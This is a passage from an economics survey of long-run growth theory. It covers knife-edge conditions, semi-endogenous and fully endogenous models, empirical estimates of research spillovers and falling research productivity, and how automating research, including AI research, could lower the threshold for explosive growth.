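Policy can matter only if the two equations don't fully determine the growth rates, which requires the equations to be identical. Two conditions must then hold exactly, a = c and b = d. If both equations are x + 0.5y = 1%, for example, variety could grow by 0.5% and quality by 1%, or variety by 0.8% and quality by 0.4%, and research spending helps determine which combination occurs. The models of the previous section satisfy both conditions because they set a and c to 1 and b and d to 0. Variety then grows at the same rate as population, and how fast quality grows depends on how much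 research people do.

The knife-edge problem gets worse when a model includes more kinds of research, such as separate work on a computer's chip, memory and screen. Li shows that with k kinds of research, fully endogenous growth needs at least k exact conditions. Strong enough links between several kinds of research can also make growth explode, a possibility this count leaves out.

Li did not think the matter was settled. Firms that do research also get better at absorbing other people's knowledge, so the strength of spillovers may depend on incentives. If so, economic forces might push the parameters towards the required values, much as wages do in Solow's model, but Li left open whether such forces exist.

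### Jones's case for population

Jones accepted that exponential growth needs an exact condition but turned the objection into a way of comparing theories. As Jones explains in his 2004 survey, every model of lasting exponential growth contains an equation of the form

dX/dt = constant · X,

and the models differ mainly in what X is. This is the linearity critique, named after the fact that the right side is linear in X. Solow's 1956 model is no exception. It produces lasting growth only if technology grows at a constant rate, which the model assumes without explanation.

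Jones judges whether linearity is plausible by asking whether doubling X would double the amount added to it each year if people's behaviour stayed the same.

| What X is | Effect of doubling X | Is linearity plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Investment rises by about 26%, if capital's exponent is one third | Only if capital has large side benefits of exactly the right size |
| A person's skills | Ten hours of study a week may add no more than before | Far from obvious |
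| Ideas | The flow of new ideas could fall, stay the same or rise | Little intuition or evidence for φ = 1 |
| Population | Twice as many people have twice as many children | A natural starting point |

Jones concludes that population growth is the "least objectionable place" for the linear equation. A model with φ below 1 needs no other linear equation, because exponential population growth is enough to produce exponential growth in technology.

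Solow was not convinced. He replied in 2003 that birth rates probably depend on population size and that social and environmental limits can make growth level off, according to Growiec's *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (2010). Biologists usually model isolated animal populations this way, with fast growth at first and a ceiling later.

Jones's argument also doesn't explain why growth would continue. If people reproduce in proportion to their number, the population equation is linear, but its constant is the birth rate minus the death rate, and nothing keeps that above zero. Jones acknowledges this, and in one of his earlier models the population ends up constant. His exact condition is the easiest of the four to believe, but birth rates have been falling towards a level at which it would produce no growth.

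### Growiec's theorems

Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that every model with exponential growth contains at least one knife-edge condition. In Jones's semi-endogenous model, φ can take any value below 1, but the exponent in the population equation must be exactly 1. If it were 1.05, a population now growing by 1% a year would become infinite in 2,000 years. If it were 0.95, population growth would slowly fade, and growth in income per person would fade with it.

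Growiec shows in the 2010 paper that any smooth growth pattern an economist specifies in advance needs an exact condition, so giving up exponential growth for something more flexible does not avoid the problem. Polynomial growth, the usual result of a φ below 1 and constant research, is an example. With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, technology rises without limit. If 0.1% of existing knowledge becomes obsolete each year, technology levels off at 400 times its initial level. Unlimited polynomial growth therefore requires the obsolescence rate to be exactly zero.

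Growiec also proves that a tiny change to the equations can turn any model of unlimited growth into one that explodes or one that levels off, as long as the change takes the right form. Take steady growth of 2% a year and add one millionth of A²:

dA/dt = 0.02 · A + 0.000001 · A².

With A starting at 1, technology becomes infinite in year 495, yet after 300 years it is only 2% higher than in an economy that grows exponentially. If the extra term is negative instead, technology never exceeds 20,000.

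Knife-edge conditions alone are no reason to reject a growth model, since the alternatives have them too. Economists can still ask how many such conditions a model needs and how plausible each one is. Growiec mentions studies from 2007 and 2008 whose evidence favours placing the exact condition on research rather than on population. He adds that no statistical test can rule out a sufficiently small deviation from φ = 1.

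The theorem applies to growth that follows an exact pattern for ever. Broader outcomes, such as explosive growth, can hold over a range of parameter values. If research input is constant in the idea production function, growth explodes for every φ above 1 and fades for every φ below 1, so only the boundary between the two outcomes requires an exact value, φ = 1.

### When φ itself changes

The idea production function assumes that φ stays the same however much people know. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, drop this assumption. They argue that growth can continue with a constant population as long as an additional piece of knowledge still helps to produce some new ideas when the stock of knowledge is already enormous. Returns to knowledge can rise or fall before the stock gets that large. They ask why a new piece of information should become completely useless because a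 great many others exist.

Their example depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily knowledge can replace researchers. With σ = 2, a simple version is

dA/dt = (√(c · A) + √R)².

If c is 1% and growth starts at 2% a year, φ is initially about 0.71. An economist who measured φ then and assumed it was constant would predict growth of 0.5% a year by the time technology had risen a hundredfold. In this model, growth is still 1.1% at that point because φ has risen to 0.96. Growth continues to fall toward 1% a year but never goes below it.

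If σ is below 1, knowledge cannot make up for a lack of researchers, and growth eventually falls to the rate of population growth. The usual idea production function with φ below 1 corresponds to σ = 1, so it too assumes an exact value. Dalgaard and Kreiner see no particular reason to believe that σ is exactly 1, and doubt that anyone could ever determine its true value from data.

However, a serious weakness of the example is that, with σ = 2, technology still grows by 1% a year when there are no researchers and R is zero. The example also requires that doubling both knowledge and research exactly doubles the flow of new ideas. If the flow instead rose by a factor of 2^1.05, growth would eventually explode, and if it rose by a factor of 2^0.95, growth with a constant research effort would fade. Dalgaard and Kreiner rule out explosive growth by assumption in their general argument. Their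 model shows that a φ below 1 today does not prove that growth will fade, but it does not show that constant growth is likely.

### Firms that enter when research pays too well

Peretto looked for the kind of force that Li had asked about. The model in *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) has constant exponential growth for a range of parameter values, even though production rises more than proportionally with the knowledge that drives growth. The economy approaches this growth rate from any starting point. With a fixed number of firms, such strong returns would normally make growth explosive.

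Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the idea by explaining how the entry of new firms offsets the strong returns. As a simplified example, suppose the reward for improving a product by a given percentage rises by 0.1% whenever firms' knowledge rises by 1%. If knowledge doubles, the reward rises by about 7%. Higher profits attract new firms with their own products until the number of firms has grown by about 7%. Each firm then has a smaller share of the market, so the reward for improving its product falls back to its original level. Firms therefore have no reason to speed up their research, and growth stays constant.

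If returns are less than proportional, the same process works in reverse. Falling profits discourage entry, so each firm serves a larger market and the reward for research recovers. In both cases the long-run growth rate depends on policy, as in other fully endogenous models. The number of firms has the same role as capital per worker in Solow's model.

Peretto's result is consistent with Growiec's theorem, because Peretto varies the parameters while keeping the form of the equations fixed, whereas Growiec allows any small change to the equations themselves. Peretto's model still answers Solow's objection as Solow stated it, because an exponent slightly above 1 no longer makes output infinite.

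Massari and Peretto also test their model on data from many countries since the Industrial Revolution. The model reduces to a single equation for how the growth rate of income per person changes over time, with a term in the growth rate and a term in its square. The squared term shows whether returns to firms' knowledge are increasing or decreasing for the economy as a whole. With increasing returns, an economy recovers more slowly the further it is from its long-run growth rate. Because the recovery is uneven, good and bad shocks of equal size don't cancel out, so their size and frequency affect average growth. Massari and Peretto find evidence of increasing returns.

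That reading of the data depends on their model. Jones's semi-endogenous model also has a squared term in its equation for dg/dt, −(1 − φ) · g², but there it reflects the growing difficulty of research, not firms entering the market. A squared term in the data is therefore not enough to distinguish between the two theories.

### What happens if the number of products is fixed

If increasing returns are real and only new firms prevent an explosion, then stopping new firms should cause one. Trammell develops this objection in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, crediting Davidson with noticing that Peretto's 2018 model implies this for most parameter values. If the range of products and total research effort were both fixed, growth would be hyperbolic. In the simplified example above, returns to knowledge would act like a φ of 1.1, so growth starting at 2% a year would blow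 up in 500 years, and much sooner if research effort also grew.

Trammell's stronger objection is that an economy could grow even faster by reducing the number of products. This objection applies to Peretto's model for all parameter values. If products could disappear without limit and researchers could switch between them instantly, output would become infinite in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell accepts that frictions in real economies rule this out, but thinks the models would still imply enormous gains from having fewer products.

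He agrees that Peretto's two models avoid the knife-edge problem, but he thinks that in doing so they make the benefits of reducing variety even less believable.

Trammell considers two solutions, which have very different consequences for an economy that automates its research. One is Young's assumption that additional research on a single product soon becomes almost useless. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If efficiency can rise by at most 5% a year, even machines that build more machines would produce only double-exponential growth. A stock of robots that initially grew by 10% a year would grow by 20% a year after 14 years and by 40% after 28, but would never become infinite.

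The alternative is that the world has wasted most of its research on needless variety. Automated researchers could then cause extremely fast growth just by coordinating on fewer products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible. His best guess is that most, but not all, of the decline in research productivity comes from technological progress getting harder, as in the semi-endogenous models.

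### Which engine wins in the long run

The semi-endogenous and fully endogenous theories could both be partly right. In 2017, Guido Cozzi combined their growth rates, first by adding them and then with a more flexible formula. The semi-endogenous rate is δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1), with φ below 1, and the fully endogenous rate depends only on the share of people in research. *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?* (Cozzi 2023) proves more general results that hold for almost any way of combining the two.

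The outcome depends on whether growth would stop if the semi-endogenous engine contributed nothing. If it would, Cozzi calls that engine essential, and long-run growth is λn/(1 − φ), as in Jones's model. For example, suppose total growth is the square root of the product of the two contributions. With φ = 0, λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth is 1%. If the fully endogenous engine contributes 2%, the semi-endogenous contribution settles at 0.5%. A subsidy that doubles the fully endogenous contribution to 4% raises growth to 1.4%, ignoring any immediate effect on the semi-endogenous engine. But faster progress makes research harder, so the semi-endogenous contribution falls to 0.25% and growth returns to 1%.

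If the semi-endogenous engine is not essential, the fully endogenous engine determines long-run growth when the population grows slowly. Suppose that the two engines' contributions add up and that the fully endogenous one is 1.5% a year. With the same φ and λ, technology then grows by at least 1.5% a year, faster than the semi-endogenous engine can sustain with population growth of 1%. That engine's contribution fades to zero, leaving long-run growth of 1.5%, which policy can change. If the population grew by 2% a year, the semi-endogenous engine would keep contributing 0.5%, and long-run growth would be 2%.

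In this example, the engine that sets long-run growth changes when population growth crosses 1.5%. With φ at −2, this threshold would be 4.5%, far above the 2% peak of world population growth. A larger share of people in research also raises the threshold. The two cases differ most clearly when the population stops growing. Growth then fades to zero if the semi-endogenous engine is essential, but continues at 1.5% if the contributions add up.

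Research productivity falls in both cases, so we cannot tell which one we live in from Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Cozzi proposes another test, in which the semi-endogenous engine is essential if fewer researchers always mean fewer new ideas. This test is difficult to apply because, even when the contributions are additive, halving both the population and the number of researchers reduces the flow of ideas as long as the semi-endogenous engine contributes anything. The two cases differ only once its contribution has disappeared.

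Cozzi shows that an essential semi-endogenous engine would still determine long-run growth if economists later discovered a third source of growth, provided the economy settles at a constant growth rate. That condition revives the original dispute, because the fully endogenous engine in his models still has a φ of exactly 1. Suppose the two engines' contributions add up. If this φ is slightly below 1, the second engine also fades, and population growth determines long-run growth. If it is 1.05 and the second engine initially contributes 1.5% a year, that engine alone would make technology infinite within about 1,300 years, whatever happened to the first.

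## Measuring spillovers, 1995–2026

Economists have tried to estimate φ because theory alone cannot determine its value. Productivity data for the American economy give estimates of about −2 if λ is 1. Estimates from patents are usually much higher, and a few reach 1. Part of the gap comes from a difference in units, and the rest arises because the effect of past ideas is hard to separate from the effect of having more researchers.

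### Why φ is hard to estimate

Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives an equation that economists can fit to data:

log(dA/dt) = log δ + λ · log R + φ · log A.

This requires figures for technology and research effort, and both are hard to measure. Productivity is the output left over after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so errors in any of these figures end up in A. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China from 1978 onwards. One study found that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year, while figures from another imply growth of around zero, because the two studies use different estimates of China's output in 1978.

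Research effort is hard to measure because it is unclear whom to count. Progress in computer chess might depend on the few people who write the leading programs, or on everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group grows much faster, which makes the returns to research look lower. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not add up all the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. National figures are also a problem because countries use each other's ideas.

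Even perfect data might not be enough to estimate λ and φ separately. Suppose research effort grows by a steady 4% a year and technology by a steady 2%. The flow of new ideas then also grows by 2% a year, and any λ and φ that satisfy 4λ + 2φ = 2 fit the equation.

| λ | φ | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All four rows fit equally well. Economists can estimate r, the growth rate of technology divided by that of research, from steady growth, but they cannot estimate φ that way. For φ, they need periods in which research sped up or slowed down, and good data on what happened next. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort fits significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research has no effect.

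Poor research data also tend to bias estimates of φ upwards. Random errors in R weaken its apparent link with new ideas, so the estimated λ is too low. The regression then attributes the missing effect to the stock of past ideas, which moves the estimate of φ down the table towards 1.

### Estimates from patents

Patents offer a direct count of ideas. The number of new patents each year measures the flow, and the accumulated total measures the stock.

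In 2000, Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared international patenting across OECD countries. They concluded that research productivity rises roughly in proportion to a country's own stock of ideas, as in Romer's model, but that ideas from other countries make it harder to produce ideas that are new to the world. Their estimates vary widely with the choice of equation. For one set of their regressions, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values of φ from 0.02 to 0.90 and of λ from 0.30 to 0.85.

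Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz (2006) used American patent data from the second half of the twentieth century and estimated φ to be at least 1. They also found that the stock of patents had only a small long-run effect on productivity, and called the combination a puzzle.

One problem with such data is that inventors mostly patent at home. Luintel and Khan (2008) studied 19 OECD countries from 1981 to 2000 in *Heterogeneous Ideas Production and Endogenous Growth*. In their sample, the United States accounts for 52.8% of patents at the American patent office but only 33.9% of inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. Luintel and Khan used the second group, which leaves out most minor inventions because patenting in all three places costs three to five times as much as patenting in one. They found that a larger domestic stock of ideas increased the flow of new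 ones, but the effect was weaker in countries that already had a large stock. Researchers also partly duplicated each other's work. Luintel and Khan found little support for the exact proportionality that fully endogenous growth requires.

Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira combined many such studies in a 2018 meta-analysis. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which means a φ somewhat below 1. A second meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, or a λ well below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* lists older American patent studies that estimated λ at between 0.12 and 0.56. Poor research data would produce low estimates of λ and high estimates of φ even if the true φ were much lower, so these results are weak evidence that φ is close to 1.

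The choice of units explains some of the gap between patent and productivity estimates of φ. If productivity is proportional to the stock of patents raised to the power k, and doubling the stock raises productivity by only 10%, then k is about 0.14. Converting φ from patents to productivity means dividing 1 − φ by k, which turns a φ of 0.6 into −1.9. But this conversion cannot move φ from one side of 1 to the other, so Abdih and Joutz's result still conflicts with the productivity estimates.

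### Slower research growth as a test

Other economists have tested the predictions of the two theories. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that steady productivity growth requires growing research effort, while the fully endogenous theory with a rising number of products predicts that it requires only a constant share of resources for research. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, pointed out that the growth of American research effort had slowed since the 1950s without a matching fall in productivity growth. They concluded that the data favour the fully endogenous theory. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, reached a similar conclusion using international data. Dierk Herzer reviewed this literature in 2022, ran his own tests, and favoured semi-endogenous theory.

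Such tests are less informative when φ is close to 1. Jones calculates that growth starting at 2% would take 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1% if φ is −2, but 203 years if φ is 0.8. Half a century of data could therefore count against a φ of −2, but it could hardly distinguish a φ of 0.8 from a φ of 1.

Results also differ between rich and poor countries. In *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2022) looked for the strong scale effect, in which more research means faster growth. They found it in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016, but not in 19 OECD countries between 1965 and 2016. They think the effect appears while a country is catching up and vanishes as it approaches its long-run growth path. Emerging economies can also grow by adopting foreign technology, which more engineers presumably help them do. The finding therefore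 has little bearing on φ, which concerns ideas new to the world.

### Research productivity in the American economy

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which avoids having to separate it from φ. They then calculate research productivity, the percentage growth per researcher, which should stay constant if φ is 1.

Bloom and colleagues calculate an "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. For the whole economy, they count all investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but includes software, books and films. Dividing by earnings is necessary because wages rise with technology, which raises the cost of a constant team of researchers. If they had divided growth by spending alone, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy where φ is 1.

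Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, mostly because of the rise in research effort.

With λ = 1, research productivity equals δ · A^(−β), so it falls by β% whenever technology rises by 1%. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology rose by about 1.65%, so β is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1, which implies a φ of −2.1. The 2020 article reports this value of β, slightly below the 3.4 in the 2017 version.

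A lower λ attributes part of the fall to crowding among researchers, which leaves less for β to explain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Bloom and colleagues' alternative estimate of 2.4 for λ = 0.75. The general formula is

β = (5.1 − 4.3 · (1 − λ)) / 1.65,

which gives the remaining rows of the table.

| λ | β | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.31 |
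| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises φ from −2.1 to −0.8 but reduces r only from 0.32 to 0.28. The figure of 3.1 is therefore best read as an estimate of 1/r. Its reliability as a measure of how past ideas affect new ones depends on the assumption that λ is 1.

Bloom and colleagues defend that assumption with three arguments. If an expanding research sector has to hire less talented people, their lower pay already reduces the effective number of researchers. Duplication may be severe when research doubles within a year but milder when it grows over decades. Economists have not agreed on any other value.

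### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues apply the same method to narrower fields. For crops, they use a narrow measure of research, which covers breeding and genetic modification, and a broad one, which adds protection against pests and weeds. The table uses their 2017 figures for crops, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Field | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
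| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, narrow | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, broad | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Soybeans, narrow | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 |
| Soybeans, broad | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| Wheat, narrow | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 |
| Wheat, broad | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | −2.7 |
| Cotton, narrow | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
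| Cotton, broad | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |

The estimate for chips uses the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers. Companies such as IBM and Samsung do many kinds of research, so Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of estimating how much of it concerned chips. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on the method, which puts φ between 0.78 and 0.86. Data from Intel alone give a 347-fold fall and a φ of about 0.6. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of chip research in 1971, so the 347-fold fall mostly reflects the growth of one company.

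Cotton is the only case in the table with a φ above 1. On the broad measure, which includes pest control, research rose only 1.7-fold in forty years while yields began to grow faster. On the narrow measure, research rose more than tenfold and φ is −1.5. Because φ exceeds 1 only when pest control research is counted, the result is not evidence of explosive progress in cotton.

In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold over the same period, and approvals per unit of research fell by a factor of 5. Bloom and colleagues also compared the number of clinical trials with the years of life saved by falling death rates. Each cancer trial was associated with a gain of more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 year in 2006. Research productivity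 had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so it can improve in a field for a time before it declines.

They give no β for medicine. They measured medical progress in years because life expectancy tends to rise by a constant number of years per decade instead of a constant percentage. An exponent calculated from such figures would depend on the units.

### More products or harder research

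Defenders of fully endogenous growth had argued that a larger economy spreads its research over more products, in which case research productivity could fall for the whole economy but stay constant for each product. The evidence on chips and crops was meant to test this, and it counts against a φ of 1 within product lines.

The opposite possibility is that individual products run out of room for improvement but new ones keep arriving, as when electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all growth comes from new products. Research productivity for the whole economy would then be constant, but it fell 41-fold.

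Chips and corn might also be too broad to count as single products. If every firm has its own product, research per firm could be constant even while total research on chips rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015, measuring their progress by the growth of sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research effort in the average firm grew by 2.4% to 8.8% a year, depending on the sample. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell ninefold, which implies a β of 1.1 and a φ of about −0.1. Fewer than 5% of these firms had roughly constant research productivity.

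The firm data are weaker evidence than the case studies. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to ideas, and a successful young company usually grows more slowly as it ages, whatever happens to its research. The main sample also excludes decades in which a firm's sales shrank. Including those decades, with growth set to 1%, still gives a fall by a factor of about 8.

These results do not rule out some fully endogenous models. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity could be constant for inventing new products if all the extra research went into improving old ones. They consider this unlikely because a growing population would normally put more people into both activities. The case studies also do not test the 2026 model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in which research productivity falls within each product but new products restore the room for improvement.

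### Critics of falling research productivity

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

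Both figures are correct and correspond to the same φ. The yearly gain in transistors rose about 1.16 million-fold while research rose 18-fold. With λ = 1, the gain per researcher is proportional to A^φ, so if φ is 0.79, a 1.16 million-fold rise in transistors produces a 64,000-fold rise in the gain per researcher. The choice of definition therefore does not affect whether φ is below 1.

The objection is stronger in medicine, where there is no estimate of φ. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life, but they use percentages for chips and crops. Guzey and colleagues show that research productivity in medicine would rise by a factor of 1.2 if medical ideas were defined logarithmically, so that each further year of life took more ideas than the last. They also reject productivity as a measure of innovation, and argue that little can be inferred about the whole economy from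 falling returns in one technology. For example, someone who studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes could not have foreseen the transistor.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same period, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually loses its value. Using agricultural data, they question whether falling research productivity caused the slowdown in growth. Their objection matters less for the long-run value of β. If research has grown by 4.3% a year for a long time, research from twenty years ago grew at the same rate, so a fixed delay leaves the calculation unchanged.

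In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the largest challenge from firm data. They tracked patenting by all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship was fairly steady. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain. The 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

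If patents are a good measure of ideas, each researcher now produces more ideas than before, which is evidence against fishing out. It is not evidence that φ = 1, which, with λ = 1, would require patents per researcher to rise as fast as the total stock of patents. Patent counts also change for reasons unrelated to invention, and Erdil and colleagues warn that new patent laws can alter what a patent means. Luintel and Khan found that internationally patented inventions per researcher fell after 1989.

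Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Weaker markets for new ideas could well have slowed growth, but slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold fall in research productivity. A market-based explanation would also have to account for why a 23-fold increase in research did not make growth much faster.

Despite these disputes, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD found considerable consensus on the basic pattern in the data.

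### Could φ still be 1 or more?

If φ and λ were both 1, a 23-fold increase in research would have raised American productivity growth 23-fold, for example from 2% a year to 46%. Growth fell instead. Official statistics may omit some of the benefits of new technology, but they could not omit enough to explain the difference.

A φ of 1 is easier to defend if extra researchers contribute very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a version in which growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers and past ideas do not make percentage gains harder. Increasing the number of researchers from 100,000 to 2.3 million would then raise growth by only 27%, a change that other influences on productivity could hide.

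A φ slightly above 1 is also hard to exclude if λ is close to zero. With φ = 1.1 and no contribution from extra researchers, growth of 2% would rise to only 2.35% in 75 years. The case against such values therefore depends on evidence that research effort matters. The lowest patent-based estimate of λ given above is 0.12. If this is correct and the slowdown in productivity growth had nothing to do with ideas, productivity growth would have been constant without the slowdown. β would then be 0.12 × 4.3/1.65, or 0.31, and φ would be 0.69, even though both assumptions favour a high φ.

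Abdih and Joutz's patent study remains an exception, and Massari and Peretto's evidence of increasing returns depends on their model of how firms enter markets. Narrow technologies such as chips can come closer to the threshold than the whole economy does, and researchers have since made similar estimates for AI software. For the economy as a whole, the productivity data do not support a φ above 1 but are consistent with a wide range of values below it.

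## Automated research and a lower threshold, 2017–2026

When φ is below 1, past ideas alone cannot make growth explode, but a feedback loop between output and research can. In Kremer's model, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas, until the demographic transition broke the loop. Machines that do research could restore it, because some of the output could be invested in more machines, which would find more ideas and raise output further.

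### Machines in the idea production function

Aghion and colleagues modelled this loop in a 2017 working paper, which became a book chapter in 2019. In their model, research is a set of tasks, such as finding papers, solving equations and sequencing genomes, and machines take over a growing share of them.

If the tasks cannot easily replace one another, those left to people limit progress, and a single round of automation has no effect on long-run growth, though steady automation raises it. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, a constant number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. When research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, this is equivalent to a research workforce that grows by 2% a year. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, technology then grows by 2%/3.1, or 0.65% a year, even with a constant population. Automation has replaced population growth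 in Jones's formula, but growth is still only exponential.

The outcome is different once machines do all the research. The idea production function becomes, leaving out constants,

dA/dt = K · A^φ,

where K is capital and λ is 1. In this version of the model, output is proportional to A and the economy invests a fixed share of it. If capital rose exactly in proportion to technology, K could be replaced with A, and the flow of ideas would be A^(1+φ), which is explosive for any φ above 0. In fact capital falls behind technology as growth speeds up, because investment takes time. Aghion and colleagues show that this delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. Full automation of research therefore lowers the threshold for φ from 1 to 0.

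Automating production has a weaker effect if ideas keep arriving at a constant rate. Output is then technology times capital, A · K, and capital grows at a rate proportional to A. If technology grows by 2% a year, the growth rate of capital doubles about every 35 years but is finite at every date.

Automation could also change φ. Scientists must learn more than their predecessors did to reach the frontier of their field, and a machine that can absorb far more of the literature might escape this burden. But as Aghion and colleagues put it, AI "would not change what is in the pond", so fishing out would still make new ideas harder to find.

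### A technology that expands its own research

The condition is easiest to derive for a single technology. Let research effort be proportional to the technology level, so that R = k · A for some constant k. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · k^λ · A^(φ+λ).

Growth is explosive if the exponent on A is above 1. Since β = 1 − φ, this means

λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

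The growth rate is now g0 · A^(λ−β), so its reciprocal changes by β − λ each year instead of β. If λ is greater than β, technology becomes infinite at time 1/((λ − β) · g0).

In the following table, λ is 1 and growth starts at 2% a year in every case. The comparison excludes any jump in research effort at the moment of automation.

| φ | r | Growth in year 50, constant research | Growth in year 50, research proportional to A | Long run with research proportional to A |
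|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.32 | 0.49% | 0.65% | growth fades |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8% | 1.33% | growth fades |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | constant 2% growth |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33% | 4.0% | infinite in year 100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.67% | 10% | infinite in year 62 |

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the condition with an example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, of which 2 become new inputs, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, 1% growth requires 4 new units, so output must also double, to 40. If output rises to 80, the same reinvestment rate gives 8 new units and 2% growth. In that case r is 2, because output doubled twice when inputs doubled once.

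Research effort could be proportional to technology for two reasons. In one case, A is the productivity of the whole economy, and higher productivity means more output, which pays for more machines. In the other, A is the quality of AI software. If new software needs half as much computation to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the condition r > 1 for the software case, ignoring limits on computing power and data. Software can also improve by becoming more capable. To get the same equation for these gains, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to them, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

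Their worked example uses λ = 1.40, which is above the usual limit of 1, and β = 1.01. Both are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation gives infinite software quality only two months later, so it must stop holding before then. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

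Most of the speed in this example comes from the initial growth rate. With λ − β = 0.39, an economy that starts out growing 2% a year takes 128 years to reach infinity, while software that doubles in quality every few months takes less than two years. The threshold is the same in both cases, but crossing it matters much sooner for a technology that already improves quickly.

### Automated research in the American economy

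For the economy as a whole, r is about one third, far too low for explosive growth in the one-technology model. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. With a population growing at rate n, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from λn/β to λn/(β − λ). For r = 1/3, this is an increase from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

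Growth could still be very fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce from the amount of text AI systems generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. At about 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers at a single company, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

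The stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If automated research effort kept growing at that pace, it would rise about 2.3-fold every year, and an r of 0.32 would give technology growth of about 30% a year. This assumes that λ stays at 1 even at this pace, which seems optimistic. The boom would also have to end eventually, although spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output and so could grow much faster than the economy for some time.

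Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for machines than for people:

- Extra human researchers come as separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system. This could raise λ.
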